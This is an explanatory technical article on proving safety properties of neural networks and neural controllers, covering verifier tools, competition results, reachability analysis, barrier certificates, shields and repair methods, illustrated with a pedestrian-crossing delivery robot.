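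Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which made it about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could handle. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

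The researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The standard test set applies four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the leading tool often needed about two seconds. Newer hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

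Verification showed that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. Each counterexample is a specific encounter between two aircraft in which the network gives advice that violates a property. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so these results don't establish whether aircraft that follow a series of advisories stay apart. That depends on the closed loop of network and aircraft.

ACAS Xu suits this method because each of its five inputs has a physical meaning. An engineer can write X in terms of distances, angles and speeds, and a pilot can judge whether Y is reasonable.

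### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Modern verifiers start with fast approximate bounds and split only when the bounds are too weak. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. For every undecided ReLU, it draws one straight line above the function and one below it. If the sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the lines are:

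$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In the two-unit network, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property without a split, whereas interval arithmetic gave only y ≤ 2. The lines give a tighter bound because they preserve how both units depend on x.

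A small change makes the problem harder. Take

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

on the same range. As x grows from 0, the output rises with it until it reaches 0.5 and then stays there, like a brake command with an upper limit. To prove y ≤ 0.5, the tool needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, because the formula subtracts the second:

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha\,(x - 0.5)$$

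Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The bound is 1 when α = 0, 0.75 when α = 0.5, and 1.5 when α = 1. The tool finds a good α for each unit by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that improves the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The best bound here is 0.75, which is not enough to prove the property.

It therefore branches on the first unit. If x ≥ 0, that unit outputs exactly x, so y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), and α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0. Both branches satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

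On a large network, α,β-CROWN keeps a list of open branches. It computes a bound for each, removes those where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. This suits graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. A split is usually on a unit deep inside the network, so it doesn't cut the input range in half as it did here. Instead, the tool adds the condition that the unit's input sum is positive (or negative) to its bound with an adjustable weight, which is the β in its name. Similar bounding lines exist for other functions, so the method also works on transformers.

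### The verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks, and a second track had another nine. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track and no incorrect answers.

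The 2026 competition was larger, with 11 teams, 13 tools and 3,373 queries in 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of the queries.

| Tool (2026, main track) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |

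The last column includes cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The newcomer Agate gave 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers and beat tools that research groups had spent years developing.

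The 94% applies only to this set of queries. The competing teams vote on which benchmarks to include, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24. Some queries are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a standard attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of all queries. But the designers of several benchmarks removed the easiest queries in advance.

A network's size is a poor guide to what a verifier has proved about it. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for the 138-million-parameter photograph classifier, but some of them allow only one pixel to change. The transformers classify only about 60% of small test photos correctly. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas the best-known robot models have billions. Even on these small transformers, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties in which each colour value may change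 by one brightness level out of 255.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the queries with a counterexample that a standard attack could find, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" would probably get the same score. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The competition results alone cannot show whether its 200 proofs are valid.

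### No formula defines a pedestrian

For the crossing robot's camera network, the natural property to prove is "if the image shows a person on the crossing, the output is 'person'". To write this as a query, an engineer would have to define X as the set of all images that show a person on a crossing. Nobody can write a formula for that set, and such a formula could itself be used to detect people on the crossing, without the network.

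Researchers instead start from one photo x₀ that a person has labelled and ask whether small changes can alter the output:

$$X = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}, \qquad Y = \{y : y_{\text{person}} > y_{\text{clear}}\}$$

This property is called local robustness. Luo and Liu note that verification research mostly concerns image classification, where correct outputs are easier to specify. The property is clearly defined but covers very little. In the competition, ε is often one or two brightness levels out of 255. If a cloud dims the street by 10%, a pixel at level 200 drops by 20 levels, and the new image lies far outside X. An image of a new person in a grey coat also lies outside X. A network that outputs "person" for every image has perfect local robustness around every photo of a person, even though it would keep the robot from ever moving.

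Networks can fail even this modest test. One competition benchmark contains three networks that read traffic signs, and the best one classifies 96% of German test images correctly. The benchmark's 45 queries test whether a network's classification can change when each pixel changes by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

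Engineers can train networks to be more robust and easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that classify small photos of animals and vehicles. One network, trained to resist changes of up to two levels, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network also correctly classifies every image within two levels. For a similar network trained to resist changes of up to eight levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof covers only images close to one test image, so any conclusion about future images would be statistical.

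Researchers have tried to replace pixel changes with physically meaningful ones. The MetaRoom benchmark moves or turns the camera in a detailed 3D scan of a room. From the scan, its designers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier checks every image within those limits. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries, proving 93 and refuting six.

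The movements are small, for example 0.00001 m in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025°. The crossing robot travels 0.2 m between decisions, so covering that distance in steps of 0.00002 m would take 10,000 proofs for one straight path through one scene. Wider steps let each pixel vary more, and the limits then include more images that no camera position would produce, such as one with half its pixels from the start of the movement and half from the end. A counterexample may therefore be an image that the camera could never record.

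Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one large network and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. X now has five dimensions, one of which is the distance to the vehicle, so an engineer can state a useful requirement. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. A benchmark for aircraft taxiing uses the same method. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude grey coats if it never learned to generate them.

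Luo and Liu improve the output condition instead. They study networks that mark particular points on an object, such as a parked aircraft, so that another program can calculate its position. The calculation tolerates small errors, but the error it tolerates at one point may depend on the errors at the others, so their method checks all the points together. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce, then searches that set for a combination of errors outside the allowed limits. The network passes if the search finds none. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the set also contains outputs that the network never produces.

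This kind of Y comes from the task, so it is more useful than requiring the label to stay the same, but a person still has to mark the correct points on the starting image. X consists of weighted averages of that image and altered copies of it. This works for changes in lighting or for a partly covered object. It works less well for movement, because the average of two photos of a person in different places shows two faint people.

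### Rounding errors

Many verifiers reason about networks as if computers did exact arithmetic. Processors round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the property is "the sum is at most 0.6", the first order violates it and the second does not. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders.

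In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The choice made a large difference for some tools. On a benchmark of 200 image queries, the tool NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 proofs and no incorrect answers. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as incorrect and NNV came last.

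The exact results could not all have been right. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 queries. Together with the other tool's 190 results, that makes 219, so the two tools must have given opposite answers to at least 19 queries, and both earned points for those answers.

Loosening a property by a tolerance can make a true property false. In 2026 the organisers fixed the checking software and required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within X. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that no rule can settle such borderline cases for every machine.

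An engineer can guard against rounding errors in a robot's processor by proving the result with a margin. If the score for "person" provably exceeds the score for "clear" by at least 0.01, rounding errors of a millionth cannot reverse the result. Rounding can also affect the verifier's calculations. PyRAT can account for this when it runs on an ordinary processor. A tool can do so by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

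### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare answer of "holds" gives an outsider nothing to check, even though a safety case would rely on that answer. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of 50 false properties with counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported that 12 of the properties hold, and CORA wrongly reported that 18 do. These answers would have looked like successful proofs if the properties had not been known to be false.

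As with machine-written proofs about software, the remedy is for the verifier to write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a small independent program checks. For the two-unit network, a certificate for y ≤ 1 could read: "Split at x = 0. On the right, y = x. On the left, y = −x." For a large network, it would list every split and the slopes and weights that give the bound in each final branch. The checker repeats the arithmetic and confirms that the branches cover all of X, which requires no search.

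A certificate can be very long because a hard query may have an enormous number of branches. The competition does not require certificates yet, but its organisers call this a long-term goal. A certificate would remove verifier bugs from φ but would not help with a badly chosen X or Y.

### Proofs after retraining

A proof about a network holds for one particular set of weights. If the manufacturer retrains the camera network on pictures of grey coats, every weight may change, and the earlier proofs won't apply to the new version. The same is true if engineers round the weights to fit the network on a smaller chip.

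When a small network is updated, the simplest option is to run the verifier again. The whole ACAS Xu set takes at most six hours at the competition's time limits, which is little compared with the usual testing of an aircraft system. Large networks are harder to re-verify. In the experiments on robustly trained image networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 3,000 of 60,000 queries, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A manufacturer might update its network every week.

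A verifier can save work by keeping the splits from the old proof. Suppose retraining changes the two-unit network to

$$y = 1.05\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.98\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The same split at x = 0 gives y ≤ 1.05 on the right and y ≤ 0.98 on the left. These two small calculations prove that the new network meets a requirement of y ≤ 1.1, but it violates a requirement of y ≤ 1. Reusing a proof this way works best when retraining changes the weights only slightly and the old proof had some margin.

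An engineer can also prove a property in advance for a range of weights. If both weights in this example may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, y never exceeds 1.1, so the guarantee survives any retraining that keeps the weights within those limits. The latest version of NNV can analyse changes in the weights as well as in the inputs. The range has to be fairly narrow, because uncertainty about every weight adds up from layer to layer and soon makes the bounds too loose to prove anything. Retraining to recognise a new kind of clothing could easily move the weights outside that range.

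## Proofs about a neural network that steers a physical system

A proof about a network covers one command at a time, but a vehicle's path depends on a long series of commands. Suppose one network controls both the crossing robot's motor and its brakes. A verifier proves that the network always brakes at 1 m/s² or more when a person is on the crossing and the line is less than 2.2 m away. The network might still accelerate the robot to 2.5 m/s just before that point. Braking at 1 m/s², the robot then needs 2.5²/2 ≈ 3.1 m to stop, so it drives into the crossing even though every command satisfied the property.

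To rule this out, a verifier has to analyse the whole closed loop, including the equations of motion and the timing of the decisions.

### Reachability analysis step by step

The reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from given starting states. Tools compute it by repeating four steps:

1. Take a set of possible states, such as every speed from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give in those states, using the bound propagation described for single networks.
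3. Use the equations of motion to bound all the states that can follow, up to and including the next decision.
4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe. If none is, go back to step 2 with the new set.

Suppose a small network slows the robot to 1.4 m/s before a wet stretch of pavement. At speed v it commands a deceleration of 2(v − 1.4), updated every 0.1 s. For speeds from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s, the commands lie between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s². The next speed therefore lies between 1.9 − 0.12 = 1.78 m/s and 2.0 − 0.10 = 1.90 m/s.

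| Decisions | Actual speeds (m/s) | Computed speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 to 2.00 | 1.90 to 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 to 1.88 | 1.78 to 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.72 to 1.78 | 1.68 to 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.56 to 1.60 | 1.46 to 1.70 |
| 10 | 1.45 to 1.46 | 1.15 to 1.77 |

The computed range always contains the actual one, so the method is sound. But the computed range widens by 20% at every step, while the actual range narrows by 20%. It widens because the calculation pairs the lowest speed with the hardest braking, although the network brakes hardest at the highest speed. After one second, the robot's speed is always below 1.5 m/s, but the computed range is too wide to prove it.

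One remedy is to keep the command as a formula in v, so that the next speed is 0.8v + 0.28, which gives the exact range. Tools similarly use polynomials plus an error term, but with real networks and curved motion some error remains and builds up.

The other remedy is to split the starting set. With ten pieces, each 0.01 m/s wide, the highest computed speed after one second is 1.495 m/s, which proves the requirement. Splitting each variable's range into ten is practical for one variable, but a drone with 12 variables would need 10¹² pieces.

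### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks: CORA, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach. These are some of the results:

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
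|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 3.2 s or less |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Aeroplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Robot driving round an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | CORA proved it in 7 minutes, CROWN-Reach in just over 2; JuliaReach could not |
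| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The cart has a third as many as the quadrotor, but its network makes a decision every 0.02 s, so errors can build up over 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA's proof for the cart restricts each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original range, so it covers only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the original starting states.

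The spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failed proof attempts to this nonlinear requirement. JuliaReach did prove that the spacecraft meets the requirement for half the range of starting speeds, and the controller behaved correctly in simulations.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark has a second network, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for that network and 412 seconds for the ordinary one, and JuliaReach could verify only the one trained on sets.

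The timing assumption can reverse a result. For a controller that swings a pendulum into a required range, three tools modeled the network as reading the angle every 0.05 s and proved the property. Another tool, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results are correct for their own models, so an engineer has to find out which model fits the real controller.

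These problems are small. No network has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, which is far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation, without a physical system. The starting sets are also narrow. In the car benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by less than 1%, and the only scenario is that the car ahead brakes suddenly. All the networks receive the state as numbers rather than images. The list of solved and unsolved problems is almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

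### Collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to turn, each concerned a single advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

The setup makes the task as easy as possible for the networks. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed. Every second, the system picks one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. That network commands a weak turn of 1.5° per second, a strong turn of 3° per second, or no turn. A run is unsafe if it begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart and ends with them at the same altitude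 and less than 500 feet apart.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small groups by position, heading, speed and previous advisory.
2. For each group, compute the states from which the aircraft would have got there in one second under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on those states and keep the ones where they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to count as a starting state, which gives a collision course.

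Step 3 involves infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran changed the system to round its inputs before the networks use them, initially to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. This leaves a finite number of inputs to run through the networks, whatever their size or design. For a fixed turn, the backward step is also exact, so errors don't build up as they do in forward reachability analysis.

The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups and usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the collision courses on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four cases:

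- A fast intruder comes into range and the network commands a turn at once, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. A property that requires a turn here would hold, and the aircraft would still collide.
- An aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it. The network turns it back into the intruder's path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides with an intruder whose altitude differs at first.
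- After more than two and a half minutes, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's bearing passes from −180° to +180°. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

The second case also shows a weakness in the usual evaluation of such systems, which compares the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system can score well by preventing many collisions even if it causes some that would not otherwise have happened.

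Random simulation would have found some of these problems. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the same number of encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions. The aircraft in those simulated collisions never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision of this kind at 964 feet per second.

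Bak and Tran also proved that no collision course exists if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs more finely. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. It does not cover the original networks, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. A bigger gap is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 feet per second each could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

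The collisions are stronger evidence than the proof, because they occurred even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns, assumptions that make collisions less likely. But they were found in an early prototype, so they are weak evidence about later versions.

### Certificates that cover all future time

Forward reachability analysis usually stops after some number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy a few conditions at every point. Together, these conditions imply something about the system's entire future, so the proof doesn't need to follow the system through time.

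A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target state x*. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the function V must satisfy:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(g(x)) < V(x) \;\text{ for every other } x$$

V works like height in a bowl, with each step taking the system lower until it reaches the bottom. For the network that slows the robot to 1.4 m/s, V(v) = (v − 1.4)² satisfies these conditions. The next speed is 0.8v + 0.28, so the difference from 1.4 shrinks by a fifth and V falls to 64% of its previous value. This one calculation covers every later decision, whereas the computed range in the table was too wide to be useful after ten decisions.

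A barrier certificate shows that a system never becomes unsafe. The function B must satisfy three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 at the next decision and at all times in between.

To become unsafe, the system would have to go from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which the last condition forbids.

### The braking rule for the crossing robot

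Suppose a person is on the crossing and the robot, at distance d from the line and speed v, brakes at a = 1 m/s². The barrier is the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has:

$$B(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d$$

At 2 m/s, B ≤ 0 if the robot starts braking at least 2 m from the line. Past the line, d is negative and B is positive. During 0.1 s of braking, the robot travels 0.1v − 0.005 m and v²/2 falls by the same amount, so B stays constant and the robot stops before the line. Harder braking makes B fall.

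The wait for the next decision can add 0.2 m, and every camera frame in which the network misses the person adds another 0.2 m. With k missed frames, the required distance is:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + 0.1\,v\,(1 + k) \;=\; 2 + 0.2\,(1+k) \;\text{ metres at 2 m/s}$$

If a person steps out when the robot is 2.2 m from the line, the results are:

| Missed frames | Distance needed | Speed at the line |
|---|---|---|
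| 0 | 2.2 m | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 2 | 2.6 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 5 | 3.2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 10 | 4.2 m | 2.0 m/s |

Engineers can use this formula to replace the assumption "the network never misses anyone" with a weaker one, such as "it never misses a person in more than five frames in a row". To stop within 2.2 m even after five misses in a row, the robot must slow down by about a fifth, to 1.58 m/s.

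If the network misses a person in a grey coat in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, so misses in successive frames are not independent. Assuming independence would understate the probability of five misses in a row, putting it at one in ten billion for a network that misses one frame in 100.

### How a network proposes a certificate

Engineers can find B for the braking robot by hand. For more complicated systems, they can train a network to be the certificate. Training penalises the network at sampled states where the conditions fail, and a verifier then checks all the states. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers add it to the training data, then train and verify again.

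*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do the check with α,β-CROWN. The tool combines the controller, the equations of motion and V into one large function, V(g(x)) − V(x), and tries to prove that it is negative with the same kind of linear bounds it uses for a single network. Where the bounds are too weak, it splits the set of states into pieces instead of splitting individual units, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

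α,β-CROWN checks box-shaped sets, while a certificate usually applies to a rounded region such as V(x) ≤ ρ. Engineers therefore have the tool prove, for every x in a surrounding box, that x is outside the region or the condition holds. The check also needs a tolerance, because V cannot decrease at the target. One example in the tutorial requires V to shrink by a tenth at each step, with a tolerance of one millionth. This proves that V gets arbitrarily close to 0.00001 or falls below it, but not that V decreases any further.

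If the search for a certificate fails, the system may still be safe. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies systems whose networks can remember earlier inputs. It proves that no algorithm can decide every requirement that has no time limit for these systems, but that requirements with a time limit are decidable.

### Splitting the proof between a network and its surroundings

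Another way to cover all future time is to divide the work between a network verifier and a proof assistant. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, look for a property P of the network that is enough to make the whole system safe, and prove two statements:

$$P(\text{network}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{for every } f:\; P(f) \rightarrow \text{the system controlled by } f \text{ satisfies } \psi$$

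A network verifier proves the statement on the left. People prove the one on the right in a proof assistant, which can handle equations of motion and unlimited time. A language called Vehicle translates P for both tools, so that they use the same property.

One example from Daggitt and colleagues is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and P requires its steering command to be within 1.25 of s′ − 2s for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25. They proved in four proof assistants that the car never leaves the road if its network satisfies P.

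The statement on the right covers every function f, so it still holds after a manufacturer retrains the network, and only P has to be checked again. The proof assumes that sensor errors are small, which is reasonable for a position sensor. The assumption does not fit a camera network that reports "clear" when a person is on the crossing, because no bound like 0.25 describes that error.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied the same approach to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Its property P is:

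$$\text{current concentration} + \text{peak added by the new dose} \;\le\; \text{safe limit}$$

If the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The concentration left over from earlier doses can then only fall, so the total never exceeds the limit. The same argument works for every later dose, so the proof holds for any length of time. The verifier Marabou checked P for the network, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the rest of the proof, which Daggitt and colleagues report is about 1,200 lines long.

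The guarantee applies to a simple model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that gives almost no drug would also satisfy P. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

The formal requirement also has a gap, because its total includes only the doses that the system has given. Any drug in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is missing from the total afterwards. This is probably easy to fix, because the initial amount also declines, but it is another example of a machine-checked proof of a slightly wrong statement.

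### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Retraining a controller that fails verification may fix the fault but introduce new ones elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which changes only the commands involved in the failure. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command per cell.

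ReachECO runs a forward reachability analysis until it reaches a set of states from which the controller's next command may be unsafe. It then tries other commands for those states. If none helps, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It collects the necessary changes, looks for one controller that satisfies them all, and repeats the reachability analysis.

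The researchers tested the method on three tasks:

- **Following another car.** ReachECO repaired all five controllers, in about 19 seconds each, with no information beyond what counts as a collision. The proofs have no time limit, because the analysis eventually reached a set of states that the car never leaves. The controllers' average score on the driving task also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.
- **Docking a spacecraft.** It repaired all three controllers and proved them safe until they docked. In the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.
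- **Driving round an obstacle.** The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells.

In the last case, the possible failure may have been a rare event that the simulations missed or may have existed only in the over-estimated reachable set. Either way, the proof succeeds after the repair. The docking result does not solve the ARCH-COMP benchmark, because ReachECO used its own cell-based controllers instead of the benchmark's ordinary network. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge.

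### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield leaves the learned controller unchanged and checks each command before it takes effect. For the crossing robot, the shield calculates where the command would put the robot 0.1 s later. If the robot could still stop from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes at 1 m/s².

Suppose a person is on the crossing and the network proposes to keep driving at 2 m/s. If the robot is 2.25 m from the line, it will have 2.05 m left at the next decision, which is enough to stop, so the shield allows the command. If it is 2.15 m away, it will have only 1.95 m left, so the shield brakes. The proof involves only the stopping formula and the fallback controller, so designers can use a network of any size and retrain it without a new proof.

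The shield must act well before the robot reaches the line. If it blocked only commands that would take the robot over the line within 0.1 s, it would first act less than 0.2 m away, and the robot would enter the crossing at about 1.9 m/s. Kresse and colleagues make the same point about a car already going too fast to brake. They use the term "losing set" for the states from which failure is unavoidable, which designers need to know to build a shield. For the robot, a one-line formula gives this set. For complicated systems, it may be impossible to compute exactly, although Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can approximate it for systems with few variables. Designers can use a larger, simpler set instead, but the shield then intervenes when it doesn't have to.

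A gentler shield makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the system safe. Sirman and colleagues mention control barrier functions, which find this change by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. At 2.15 m, the robot only has to brake at about 0.25 m/s² so that it can still stop from its next position. The required braking then increases if the network keeps outputting a command to drive.

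A fallback controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A delivery robot can stop before the crossing, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A dosing system can withhold the drug, which protects the kidneys but leaves the infection untreated.

The proof still depends on the brakes and the sensors. If wet leaves halve the braking, the robot needs 4.2 m to stop instead of 2.2 m, and the shield acts too late. Designers can assume the weaker braking everywhere, but then the robot must slow down much earlier for every pedestrian. A run-time monitor of the brakes can also update the stopping formula, but it detects the weaker braking only when the robot brakes on the leaves, so the first stop may be dangerous.

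Engineers can easily allow for small sensor errors if they know their size. If the distance reading can be 0.1 m too high, the shield should act 0.1 m earlier. Ignoring an error can have serious consequences. If the speed sensor reads 1.8 m/s when the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, the shield does not act until the robot is less than 1.8 m from the line, and the robot enters the crossing at 0.6 m/s or more.

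If the shield relies on the same camera network to detect people, it will not brake for a person the network misses. A separate radar or ultrasonic sensor that detects any object on the crossing would respond to a grey coat as well as a red one. The proof would then assume that every person produces a strong enough echo, which engineers can measure for different clothes, angles and distances. The robot would also stop for shopping trolleys and perhaps for plastic bags. Stopping at every crossing would remove the camera from the proof that the robot stops in time, but the robot would still have to decide when to set off again.

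## Guarantees against the worst opponent

The intruder in Bak and Tran's collision courses flies straight at constant speed. A real pilot would see the other aircraft and might turn. Pedestrians also react to delivery robots. An engineer who wants a guarantee for such encounters has to decide how to model the other party.

A proof that assumes a pedestrian will follow a fixed path no longer applies if the pedestrian swerves. A random model based on how often people swerved in the past can become inaccurate, because people change their habits when the robot's behavior changes. For example, more of them may step out in front of the robot once they notice that it always gives way. Game theory instead treats the pedestrian as a player with a goal and a set of possible moves.

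### A robot and a person in a narrow passage

The crossing robot and a person enter a narrow passage from opposite ends. At the same moment, each chooses to keep to the north wall or the south wall. The robot's outcome is 1 if they choose different walls and pass safely, and 0 if they choose the same wall and block each other.

A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, such as "always take the north wall". It may involve chance, as in "toss a coin". In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the person in this version wants to block the robot.

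Let the robot take the north wall with probability p. It passes with probability 1 − p if the person takes the north wall, and with probability p if the person takes the south wall. To find the best guarantee v, the engineer solves a small linear program:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-p \ge v,\;\; p \ge v,\;\; 0 \le p \le 1$$

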